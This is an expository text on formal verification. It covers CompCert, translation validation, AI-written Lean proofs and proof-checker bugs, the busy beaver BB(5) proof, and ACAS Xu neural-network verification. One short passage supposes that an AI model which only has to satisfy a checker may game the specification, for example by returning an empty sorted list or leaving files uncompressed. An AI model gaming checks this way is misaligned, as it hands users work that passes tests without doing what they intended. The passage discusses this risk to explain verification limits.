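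Testing with Csmith found no errors in CompCert's middle passes, where other compilers had many. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could find no wrong translations, even after about six years of processor time. Csmith did not generate floating-point arithmetic or recursive functions, so it left parts of the compiler untested. The results are still strong evidence for the proof, because the errors that testing did find in CompCert occurred where the proof did not apply or where its definitions were wrong.

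CompCert's developers responded to the front-end bugs by extending the verified part of the compiler. Errors in definitions are harder to catch, because there is nothing more basic to prove the definitions against. Sandrine Blazy, who worked on CompCert with Leroy, describes one method on a page for ETAPS, a group of European software conferences. The team defined the meaning of C in different styles and proved the versions equivalent, so a mistake in one version was likely to make the proof fail.

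### Checking each translation

Translation validation leaves the compiler unproved. A second program, the validator, compares each source program with its translation:

```
translate S into C
if the validator approves S and C, return C
otherwise, report an error
```

If someone has proved the validator sound, these three lines make up a verified compiler in the same sense as CompCert, even if the translator is full of bugs. Whether two programs behave alike is undecidable in general, so a sound validator must sometimes reject a correct translation. Validation also takes extra time whenever the compiler runs. But the compiler's developers can rewrite the translator without writing a new proof. The seL4 group's check of its compiled kernel is an example of translation validation.

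CompCert combines both methods. When it assigns variables to registers, it must not put two variables that are live at the same time in the same register. Finding a good assignment is an NP-hard problem, and the usual shortcuts are difficult to prove correct. Leroy therefore used unproved code to find the assignment and proved a small checker for it. With 100 variables and 32 registers, there are about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ possible assignments, but the checker compares at most 4,950 pairs of variables. If it finds a conflict, compilation stops with an error.

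Proof-carrying code extends this idea to programs from strangers. The supplier sends machine code with a proof that it meets a specification, such as never accessing memory outside a certain region. The recipient runs a small checker on the code and the proof, so they don't need to trust the supplier or the supplier's compiler. If someone alters the code in transit, the checker rejects it unless the proof is still valid for the altered code, in which case that code also meets the specification.

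### Why checking a proof is easier than finding one

A checker goes through the steps of a proof once and stops. Someone looking for a proof does not know in advance how long it will be, and no algorithm can give a useful limit on its length.

To see why, consider proofs that a given program halts. Every program that halts has such a proof, because a record of its run is one. Suppose an algorithm could compute, from any program's text, an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof that the program halts, if there is one. We could then check every text up to that length, and if none was a valid proof, we would know that the program never halts. This would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. Some short true statements must therefore have only enormously long proofs.

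Checking a proof is easy only relative to its length, so a very long proof can still be hard to check. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that one of its AI models had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for the Lean proof assistant. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena mathematics blog, describes an attempt to check it that ran out of memory and succeeded only after Anthropic provided a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

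### Proofs and programs written by AI

An AI model that writes proofs is like the untrusted supplier of proof-carrying code. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks each proof the model writes, so a proof can be verified without verifying the model.

AI has greatly reduced the work needed for such proofs. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that people needed about 20 work-years to write the 500,000-line formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres. AI took 11 days to write the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem was the last item on a 20-year-old list of 100 theorems to formalise, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026).

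The method also works for software. In his March 2026 talk *Lean*, de Moura, who created the proof assistant of that name, reported that a general-purpose AI model had converted zlib, a widely used compression library, from C to Lean. The new version passed zlib's tests, and the model then proved it correct for every input. The proof covers the Lean version, not the C code that most computers run.

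AI-written proofs have also made the correctness of proof checkers more important. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it, although it was not a valid proof. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces this to a missing check in Lean's kernel. The developers fixed the bug an hour after receiving a report. An independent checker, nanoda, had also accepted the proof, because the version used had a different bug.

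Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that second checkers are worthwhile and knows of no case in which one caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. De Moura replies that the false proof needed two unrelated bugs, and that nanoda's developers had already fixed the one in their checker. An up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof, so the incident is a better reason to update checkers than to abandon them.

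Another remedy is to prove the checker correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent under close supervision by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. The theorem is that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it cannot accept a proof of a contradiction unless set theory is inconsistent. It checks the 2.5 million lines of Lean's main mathematical library in about 100 seconds.

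The official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, but bugs in Lean's compiler could still affect the running program. So Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another language, Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug would now have to occur in both languages to let a false proof through. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that when an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

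### Whether the theorem is the intended one

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The company said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was providing Lean versions of many of the proofs. According to Xena, about 45% of the papers have Lean code. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

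A successful check proves only the statement in the code. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main result. One paper proves an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer noted in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

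A mismatch can be hard to see. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. It looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Any attempt to prove it would fail, so this mistake is less dangerous than one that makes a statement easier to prove. Some statements also depend on so many definitions that few people could check them. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's main library.

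*Palomar* (Tao, 2026) lists three things to check: that Lean accepts the proof, that the proof adds no axioms of its own, and that the formal statement means the same as the informal one. A program can do the first two. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026) presents LeanTrail, a tool that uses a language model for the third. For each definition, lemma or theorem in a paper, an ordinary program selects up to 20 candidates from the Lean code. The language model judges whether any of them is equivalent to the paper's version or only partly matches it. Another ordinary program checks whether the proof depends on an unfinished step. The model is not given that result, so it cannot mark an unproved statement as proved.

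In one project, the paper's theorem required a single constant that works in all cases, while the Lean version let the constant depend on the case. The order of "for every" and "there is" changes the meaning of a statement. For example, "for every number there is a larger one" is true, but "there is a number larger than every number" is false.

Two people who knew Lean classified 98 items from three projects, and LeanTrail agreed with them on about 92% with either of two language models. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, 17.9% of the items it reported as fully formalised were not. With GPT-6 Sol it made no such errors but recognised only about half of the fully formalised items, so it was sound on this sample but far from complete. Only seven of the 98 items were fully formalised, so the sample is small, and Venturim and colleagues advise that a person confirm every positive result.

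*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that no algorithm can determine in general whether a formal statement matches the mathematical prose it represents, because resolving the ambiguities in such prose is harder than the halting problem. A mathematician can still often tell whether a particular statement matches. The paper also reports that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the written proof published with it. If the formal statement is the intended one, the theorem is still true, because Lean checked a proof of it, but that check does not support the written argument that people read.

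A program can also meet its specification without doing what was intended. If a sorting program only has to output a list in increasing order, it can always return an empty list. If a compression program only has to restore every file exactly, it can leave the files uncompressed. A model that only has to satisfy the checker may produce programs like these, so the specification has to rule them out.

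### Would anyone trust a proof that nobody reads?

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that program verification would fail because it lacked the social process behind mathematics. Mathematicians trust a theorem after colleagues have read the proof, discussed it and used it in their own work. The three argued that nobody would do this for a 20,000-line proof about a 300-line program, so believing the result would be blind faith. They accepted that people could prove small algorithms correct but saw no way to extend this to real software, much of which consists of improvised user interfaces and error messages. They predicted that a verifier would never report success on such software.

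Later projects refuted the prediction for some substantial programs, including CompCert and seL4. Lipton's own blog reported the Csmith result about CompCert in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019). Proof checkers also weaken the argument about trust, because people no longer have to read the long proof. They have to trust the checker and understand the statement, and the checker and statement can both go through the social process that the three authors described. Breitner counts 36 independent checkers for Lean in one public collection. Mathematicians also rely on results they haven't checked themselves. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" that arises because no researcher can personally verify every result.

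People still write proofs for each other. At Axiom, a company whose AI system produces Lean proofs, mathematicians add a conventional explanation to each one, and peer-reviewed journals have published some of the results, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026).

The objection still applies to specifications. Yang and colleagues write that automated verification cannot catch many compiler bugs because nobody wrote down precisely what the compiler should do. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis also warned that programmers who believe in a proof will remove safeguards that then seem unnecessary. CompCert's faulty PowerPC instruction supports the warning, since a check in the assembler, outside the proof, stopped it.

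### Outputs with no specification

In *Verifying a compiler*, Leroy (2011) calls compilers "complicated programs with a simple specification". Much of what people ask AI models for has no such specification. Good advice on whether to have an operation, or how to end a strike, depends on what the person values, on facts that both the person and the model may lack, and on how other people will react. We could write a formal condition for good advice, but the hard part would be capturing what we meant, and we would have no proof that we had done so.

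A checker can verify only part of a plan. If the map and travel times are right, it can confirm that a delivery plan visits every address, never overloads a truck and fits within the drivers' hours, but not that a road will be open tomorrow or that the customer wanted the parcel. In a plan to calm a financial panic, the parts a checker can confirm, such as the arithmetic, are rarely the parts in doubt. A program can likewise check any calculations and quotations in an essay, a diagnosis or a negotiating strategy, but the judgment that connects them has to be assessed by other means.

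## The busy beaver project: deciding every five-state machine

The claim "this machine eventually halts" has an exact meaning, unlike "this advice is good", but no algorithm can decide whether it is true for every Turing machine. There are only finitely many machines of any given size, however. In 2024 an online group, most of whose members had no academic post, finished determining whether each five-state machine halts when started on a blank tape.

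### The longest run that ends

At each step, a Turing machine looks up its current state and the symbol under its head in an instruction table. The entry gives a symbol to write, a direction to move and the next state. "State" here means a row of this table. The full contents of the machine's memory, meaning the tape, the position of the head and the current state, make up its configuration. Here is a machine with two states:

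```
     on 0                   on 1
A    write 1, right, to B   write 1, left, to B
B    write 1, left, to A    halt
```

If this machine starts in state A on a tape of 0s, it halts at its sixth step and leaves four 1s. Some two-state machines run forever from this start, but those that halt take at most six steps. The busy beaver number BB(n) is the most steps that any machine with n states and the symbols 0 and 1 takes if it starts on a tape of 0s and eventually halts. So BB(2) = 6. Tibor Radó introduced the idea in 1962 to give a simple example of a function that no algorithm can compute.

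An algorithm that computed BB(n) for every n would solve the halting problem. To decide whether program p halts on input x, we could build a Turing machine that writes x on a blank tape and then runs p. If this machine has n states, we compute BB(n) and run the machine for that many steps. If it is still running, it will never halt, because its run is longer than the longest one that ends. An upper bound on BB(n) would work just as well, so no computable function stays above BB(n) for every n.

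This doesn't prevent anyone from finding BB(n) for one particular n. By 1983, researchers had proved that BB(3) = 21 and BB(4) = 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. To prove that this is BB(5), someone had to show that every other five-state machine either halts within that many steps or never halts.

### Shortening the list

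A five-state machine's table has ten entries. Each is either "halt" or one of 20 instructions (two symbols, two directions and five next states), so there are 21¹⁰ possible tables, about 16.7 trillion. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) explains how the project reduced these to 181,385,789.

The method starts with an empty table and fills in an entry only when a run reaches it, branching into one machine for each way of filling it. If the first entry is "write 0, right, to A", the machine moves right over blank cells forever and never uses the other nine entries, so one argument covers all 21⁹ (about 794 billion) tables that begin this way. The method also skips machines that are the same as one already listed except for having states renamed or left and right swapped.

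Deciding whether a run ever reaches an empty entry is itself a halting problem, so the project had to list the machines and decide them at the same time, and nobody could know the exact length of the list until the proof was finished.

### Deciders

In the project, a decider is a program that examines a machine and always stops with the answer "halts", "never halts" or "unknown". A "halts" or "never halts" answer is always correct, but every decider answers "unknown" for some machines. Together, the deciders only had to settle the project's finite list of five-state machines.

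The simplest kind looks for a repeated configuration. Take this machine:

```
     on 0                   on 1
A    write 1, right, to B   write 0, right, to B
B    write 0, left, to A    halt
```

The machine writes a 1 and moves right, moves back, erases the 1 and moves right, then moves back again. After these four steps the tape is blank, the head is where it began and the state is A again. Since the configuration determines everything that follows, the machine will repeat the four steps forever. The complete check of the toy calculator used the same argument, but on an endless tape a machine can run forever without repeating a configuration, for example by writing a 1 and moving right at every step.

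The project's loop decider handles this case too. It records the state and the symbol read at each step, and looks for a sequence that occurs twice in a row. Suppose the head starts both repetitions at the right-hand end of the visited part of the tape, and is further right the second time. Then the next repetition must be the same, because every cell the head reads in it is either one it passed over in the previous repetition or a blank cell it has never visited. Either way, the symbol matches the one it read in the corresponding place one repetition earlier. The same argument works for leftward movement. Running each machine for only 130 steps and checking whether it halted or entered such a loop settled nearly 97% of the list.

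Other machines never halt and never loop:

```
     on 0                   on 1
A    write 1, left, to B    write 1, right, to A
B    write 1, right, to C   write 1, left, to B
C    halt                   write 1, right, to A
```

This machine sweeps back and forth over a block of 1s and adds a 1 at each end, so every sweep is longer than the last. It could halt only by reading a 0 in state C, and an invariant proves that it never does. In state B, the cell to the right of the head always holds a 1, because the machine can only enter state B, or stay there, by writing a 1 and moving left. It can only enter state C by moving right from state B, so in state C the head is always on a 1.

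The second decider finds such invariants automatically. It is a form of abstract interpretation that tracks only the symbols near the head and which short strings occur farther out. Later deciders use more detailed descriptions of the tape. For 40 machines, the proof contains an invariant that someone found beforehand, in some cases after weeks of computer search, and the proof assistant only checks it.

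| Method | Never halt | Halt |
|---|---|---|
| Short runs and loop detection | 126,994,099 | 48,379,711 |
| Invariants about short strings | 6,005,142 | 0 |
| Invariants about repeated blocks | 6,577 | 0 |
| Invariants supplied in advance | 40 | 0 |
| Runs of up to 47,176,870 steps | 0 | 183 |
| Individual proofs | 13 | 0 |
| Reduction to a machine already settled | 24 | 0 |

### The last thirteen machines

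Thirteen machines needed individual proofs because no decider settled them. Georgi Georgiev, known online as Skelet, had singled out all of them in 2003 while working alone. One runs for about 5.4 × 10⁵¹ steps before it enters a loop, and each round of the loop takes more than 8 billion steps. Another keeps two counters in a number system based on the Fibonacci sequence and would halt if they ever got out of sync. The last one settled, Skelet #17, has a computer-checked proof of almost 7,000 lines.

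In spring 2024 a contributor known as mxdys released a complete proof for the Coq proof assistant, since renamed Rocq. It shows that the deciders are sound and then runs them inside Coq on every machine in the list, which Coq also generates. This takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. Someone who trusts Coq only has to read a 121-line file that defines Turing machines and states the theorem. The Coq proof also confirmed Allen Brady's 1983 result for BB(4). Brady's proof required more trust because he had inspected printouts of the last few machines until he was satisfied that none would stop.

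BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), the project's monthly newsletter, reports that Marcelo Fornet used the AI model Claude to translate the BB(5) proof into Lean in July 2026. His translation left out two of the thirteen machines, but their proofs followed within two weeks, so two proof assistants have now checked the result.

The theorem covers only runs that start on a blank tape. In 2025 Blanchard and colleagues listed as an open question whether any five-state machine is universal. If one is, no algorithm can decide, for every starting tape, whether that machine halts.

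### Six states

The shortened list for six states has about 33 billion machines. The machine with the longest known run that ends takes more steps than a tower of 2s (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 2s. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that mxdys found this machine in June 2025, nine days after setting the previous record. Nobody can simulate such a run step by step, so researchers have to prove rules that summarise huge numbers of steps at once.

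BB(6) is still unknown. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, 608 machines remained undecided on 30 October 2026, counting equivalent machines as one. Some of them encode problems that resemble the Collatz conjecture, which states that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd.

The best-known of the six-state machines is Antihydra, which computes the sequence 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on, where each number is one and a half times the previous one, rounded down. The machine also keeps a counter that starts at 0, adding 2 for every even number and subtracting 1 for every odd number. It halts if it reaches an odd number when the counter is 0.

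If odd and even numbers turned up at random, the counter would rise by 1/2 per number on average. It is already so high that, on this assumption, the probability that Antihydra ever halts has more than 224 million zeros right after the decimal point. But the numbers are not random, and nobody has proved that odd ones never become common enough to bring the counter back down. For another six-state machine, a similar estimate gives a 40% chance of halting.

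The September 2026 issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* reports a clear increase in the number of six-state machines solved, and attributes much of it to AI solvers. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of BB(6), but they present this hopefully, because similar predictions have been wrong before. Radó called BB(4) hopeless in 1963, and Brady predicted in 1990 that nobody would prove BB(5), but both values have since been proved.

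Larger machines can encode famous problems. One with 25 states halts exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and another with 744 states halts exactly if the Riemann hypothesis is false. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 therefore also proved that the 744-state machine never halts.

### Machines that standard set theory cannot settle

Some programs cannot be proved either to halt or to run forever from a fixed set of axioms. If a program halts, a record of its run proves it, but if it never halts, there may be no proof. The theorem about halting is therefore misstated when it is summarized, as it often is, as saying that no method works for all programs but any given program can be proved to halt or not to halt.

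The standard axioms of mathematics are those of ZFC, which stands for Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice. Here is a program whose behaviour they cannot settle:

```
for every finite text, shortest first:
    if the text is a valid ZFC proof that 0 = 1, halt
```

Checking a proof is mechanical, so a patient person can turn this program into a Turing machine. If ZFC is inconsistent, its axioms lead to a contradiction and therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1, so the machine eventually halts. If ZFC is consistent, the machine never halts.

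If ZFC could prove that the machine never halts, it would also prove its own consistency. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out for every consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list. So if ZFC is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZFC cannot prove that it does. ZFC cannot prove that the machine halts either, provided that ZFC proves no false statements about which programs halt, which is a slightly stronger assumption than consistency.

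This also limits which busy beaver numbers ZFC can determine. If the machine has n states and ZFC could prove the value of BB(n), ZFC could also prove that the machine is still running after BB(n) steps and therefore never halts.

We could add "ZFC is consistent" as an axiom, and the stronger theory would prove that the machine never halts. But we could then build another machine that searches for contradictions in the stronger theory, and that theory could not settle whether the new machine halts.

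In *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* (2016), Aaronson announced a 7,918-state machine, constructed by his student Adam Yedidia, whose behaviour ZFC cannot settle. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists the machines that followed. The record for the smallest such machine stood at 432 states from August 2025 until October 2026, when several people, most working with AI models, reduced it to 215 in less than two weeks. Vladimir Reshetnikov found the 215-state machine, which was still the smallest on the wiki's list in early November, and used Claude to write a machine-checked proof about it.

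A machine can use fewer states if it searches for contradictions in a simpler theory that is consistent exactly when ZFC is. According to a post by theHigherGeometer (2026), the theory that an earlier 230-state machine checks seems to need only one axiom scheme, a template for axioms. In November theHigherGeometer also passed on news of a 192-state machine, but it tests New Foundations, a different, weaker set theory, so it doesn't break the record for ZFC.

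ZFC can prove the value of BB(5) but not of BB(215), so the first value it cannot prove is one of BB(6) through BB(215). Aaronson has conjectured that ZFC cannot prove even the value of BB(20).

### Why ordinary programs are different

People build these machines to find out how small a program can be while the standard axioms, ZFC, still can't settle what it does. They make the program's behaviour depend on whether those axioms are consistent. Ordinary software doesn't depend on this. Whether a program writes past the end of a buffer usually depends on facts about lengths and positions, which can be proved from far weaker axioms. The proofs about seL4 and CompCert took years because people had to find and write down a great many such facts, not because ZFC was too weak.

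The unprovability also disappears on a real computer. A computer with a fixed amount of memory that searched for contradictions in ZFC would eventually halt, run out of memory or repeat a state, and a record of the run up to that point would prove which of these happened. If the programmer adds a limit of a billion steps, a one-line proof shows that the program stops.

Antihydra is more relevant to programmers, because nobody designed it to be difficult. It turned up in a list of all six-state machines, and its table has only twelve entries. A useful program could contain a loop just as hard to analyse. But an engineer who can't prove that a loop ends can rewrite it, whereas the busy beaver project has to settle every machine as it is.

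## ACAS Xu: checking one trained neural network

Many neural networks contain no loops. They compute each output with a fixed number of additions, multiplications and comparisons, so they always stop, and the halting problem doesn't arise. They are still hard to verify. A training program adjusts a network's numbers until the outputs fit a set of examples, so a proof can't follow a designer's reasoning. The comparisons inside even a small network can also turn out in an astronomical number of ways. The standard test case is a set of 45 small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft.

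### The networks and the table they replaced

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3. The original design looked up a score for each advisory in a table. According to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), the table was too large for the aircraft electronics of the time, but networks trained to approximate it performed just as well in simulation.

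*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes an early prototype in which 45 networks, which together take up less than 3 megabytes, replace a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values). Its five inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs a score for each of the five advisories, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has 300 hidden units in six layers and about 13,000 adjustable numbers.

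Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But distances, angles and speeds vary continuously, so a network could still give a wrong advisory between the tested points.

### A property written as inequalities

One property that Katz and colleagues checked concerns an intruder that is close, straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. The network must not advise "clear of conflict". The region of inputs is:

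```
1,500 ≤ distance ≤ 1,800              (feet)
−0.06 ≤ direction of intruder ≤ 0.06  (radians, 0 = straight ahead)
heading of intruder ≥ 3.10            (radians, π = head-on)
own speed ≥ 980                       (feet per second)
speed of intruder ≥ 960               (feet per second)
```

The property holds if, for every input in this region, some other advisory scores lower than "clear of conflict". A violation is an input in the region for which the "clear of conflict" score is less than or equal to each of the other four. Such an input satisfies a list of linear inequalities, together with the equations that describe the network. The verifier has to find one or prove that none exists.

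### Splitting on a hidden unit

Each hidden unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant to get a sum z, and applies the rectified linear unit function, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The unit is active and outputs z when z is positive, and is inactive and outputs 0 when z is negative.

If we knew which units were active, every ReLU would reduce to "the result is z" or "the result is 0". The network would then be linear, and we could answer the question with linear programming, a fast standard method for linear inequalities. But we don't know which units are active, and each unit doubles the number of cases, so 300 units give 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

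A network that Katz and colleagues use as an example is small enough to check by hand. It has one input x, two hidden units u and w, and one output y:

```
u = ReLU(x)
w = ReLU(−x)
y = u + w
```

We want to prove that y is at most 1 whenever x is between −1 and 1. The simplest approach is to compute a range for each value, as the Linux verifier does for registers. Since x is between −1 and 1, u is between 0 and 1. Since −x is also between −1 and 1, w is between 0 and 1 too. Adding the ranges puts y between 0 and 2, which is true but too loose to prove the property. In fact, u and w cannot both be 1, because u is 1 only when x is 1, and w is 1 only when x is −1. Computing separate ranges loses this connection between u and w, just as the Linux verifier lost the connection between r6 and r9.

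Now split on u:

- **u is active:** x is between 0 and 1, so u = x is at most 1. Since −x is at most 0, w is 0. So y is at most 1.
- **u is inactive:** x is between −1 and 0, so u is 0 and w = −x is at most 1. So y is at most 1.

The two cases cover every x, which completes the proof. Two units could have required four cases, but fixing u also fixed w. In real networks, fixing some units also fixes others on a larger scale, and without this, verifying a network with 300 units would be infeasible.

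### Reluplex and its results

Before 2017, verification tools for such networks had handled only 10 to 20 hidden units. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a classic algorithm for linear programming. Simplex starts with trial values for all the variables and repeatedly repairs those outside their limits, while keeping the equations true. Reluplex uses two variables for each hidden unit, one for the sum before the ReLU and one for the result after it. These two values can be temporarily inconsistent, and Reluplex repairs them when it can. It splits on a unit only after five repairs to that unit have failed to last. It also keeps tightening the range of each variable, and after it had split on about a tenth of the units, the ranges often determined the states of all the others.

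Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on many networks and some on only one, making 171 checks in all. Reluplex proved 130, found counterexamples in 36 and ran out of time on five. The head-on property held for all 42 networks on which they checked it, and the proofs took just under eight hours in total. For another property, which limits the "clear of conflict" score when the intruder is distant and slow, Reluplex took more than four and a half days on 41 networks and timed out on the other four. The fifth timeout was on a property that covered every distance, angle and speed that the network accepts.

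Of the 36 counterexamples, 35 violated a single property, which required that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so the mistake was in the specification. The other counterexample took 11 hours to find and was a real error, an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown signs of it, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

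### Why the general problem is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding whether any input violates a given property of a given ReLU network is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a violating input serves as a certificate, as it does for circuits. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) instead uses a list of which units are active as the certificate, and linear programming then checks whether any input with that pattern of activity violates the property. This avoids relying on an input that might need an enormous number of digits.

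To prove that the problem is NP-hard, one translates logical formulas into networks. Take a formula made of clauses such as "a or b or not c", all of which must be true. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and "not c" becomes 1 − c. The clause becomes a hidden unit:

ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)) = ReLU(c − a − b)

If the inputs are all 0 or 1, this unit outputs 0 when the clause is true and 1 when it is false. The sum of these outputs is the number of false clauses, so we define a violation as an input for which the sum is 0.

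To rule out inputs such as 1/2, we also require x − ReLU(2x − 1), the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1, to be 0 for every input x. (The corresponding step in *Reluplex*, as printed, allows x = 1/2.) The network now has a violation exactly when some assignment of true and false to the formula's variables satisfies it. The problem is therefore NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer, though we can't use this worst-case result to predict how long any particular ACAS Xu network will take to check.

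### Bound propagation with branching

The best current verifiers rely mainly on bounds that are quick to compute, and split the problem into cases only when those bounds fail. A group of US universities and one German university developed the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, which bounds each unit's output with straight lines instead of fixed numbers.

In the example, both sums are between −1 and 1. Over that range, ReLU(z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2, which joins its end points. So u is at most (x + 1)/2 and w is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these gives y ≤ 1, which proves the property without splitting. The x terms cancel because these bounds, unlike fixed ranges, depend on the input.

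For a lower bound, we can choose any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1, because it never exceeds ReLU(z). If we choose slope 1 for u and slope 0 for w, we get y ≥ x, which only shows that y is at least −1. If we choose the same slope for both, we get y ≥ αx − αx = 0, which is exact. The program adjusts thousands of such slopes step by step to improve the final bound, much as a training program adjusts weights.

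When the lines are still too loose, the program splits on a unit, bounds each half separately and keeps splitting the halves it has not yet settled. In a deep network, if a unit is active, then some weighted sum z of many values is at least 0, but this may not narrow the range of any single input. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) gives a way to use this information. If z is at least 0, then y − βz is at most y for any nonnegative β. A lower bound on y − βz is therefore also a lower bound on y, and the program adjusts β to make that bound as high as possible. This takes only arithmetic that graphics processors do quickly, so the program can work on many halves at once.

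### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 in the VNN-COMP competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports eight teams, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports eleven. The main part of the 2026 competition had 3,373 checks on 467 networks. α,β-CROWN won by settling 3,164 of the checks, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

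ACAS Xu is now one of the easier benchmarks. Three tools settled all 186 checks, including the five on which Reluplex had timed out. They found 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Each check had a limit of 116 seconds, and many took two or three.

| Networks | Parameters in each | Checks | Time limit per check | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 116 seconds | 100% |
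| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 100 seconds | 61.5% |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 480 seconds | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 100 seconds | 80% |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 100 seconds | 88.5% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 20 minutes on average | 100% |

A check's difficulty depends on how much the input may change as well as on the network's size. VGG-16 has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, but some of its checks allow only one pixel to change. The percentages also depend on how the checks were chosen. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks exclude images that a basic method could verify. In another benchmark, α,β-CROWN settled only 63% of the checks, but the benchmark's designer had deliberately included many that had already taken the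 same tool a long time. Only 5% of the 60,000 checks he chose from had remained unsettled after 1,000 seconds.

One benchmark consisted of 100 networks, much like those in the NP-hardness proof, built from random logical formulas with up to 100 variables. Four tools solved all 100.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 checks and gave no incorrect results. Developers at Stony Brook University had Claude Code, an AI coding tool, write it over two months.

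### What one proof covers

A proof of this kind covers one set of weights, one region of inputs and one property. The head-on property needed 42 separate proofs because each network has its own weights. None of these proofs applies to an intruder 1,801 feet away, which is outside the input region. They also don't show that the aircraft will miss each other, since at those speeds the two are less than a second apart. Showing that a series of advisories keeps aircraft apart would require analyzing the network as it runs repeatedly.

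Retraining changes the weights and so creates a new instance. In the two-unit example, changing the first unit to u = ReLU(1.1x) makes y equal 1.1 when x is 1, which violates the property. So developers who retrain a network to fix one error have to check all its properties again, including those they had already proved. In 2017 this could take days. At the 2026 time limit, repeating all 186 ACAS Xu checks would take at most six hours, so developers could do it for every new version. Incremental verification, which *MUC-G4* (2025) applies to compressed networks, is meant to avoid starting from scratch after each change.

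### Exact numbers and computer arithmetic

The proofs above treat the network's arithmetic as exact. But computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. With 64-bit numbers, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The order can vary with the hardware, the software and the number of inputs processed together.

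*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks use instead of ReLU. In exact arithmetic it never decreases as its input grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it sometimes does. Tools that analyse the network's actual program code can account for such effects, but they work poorly on large networks.

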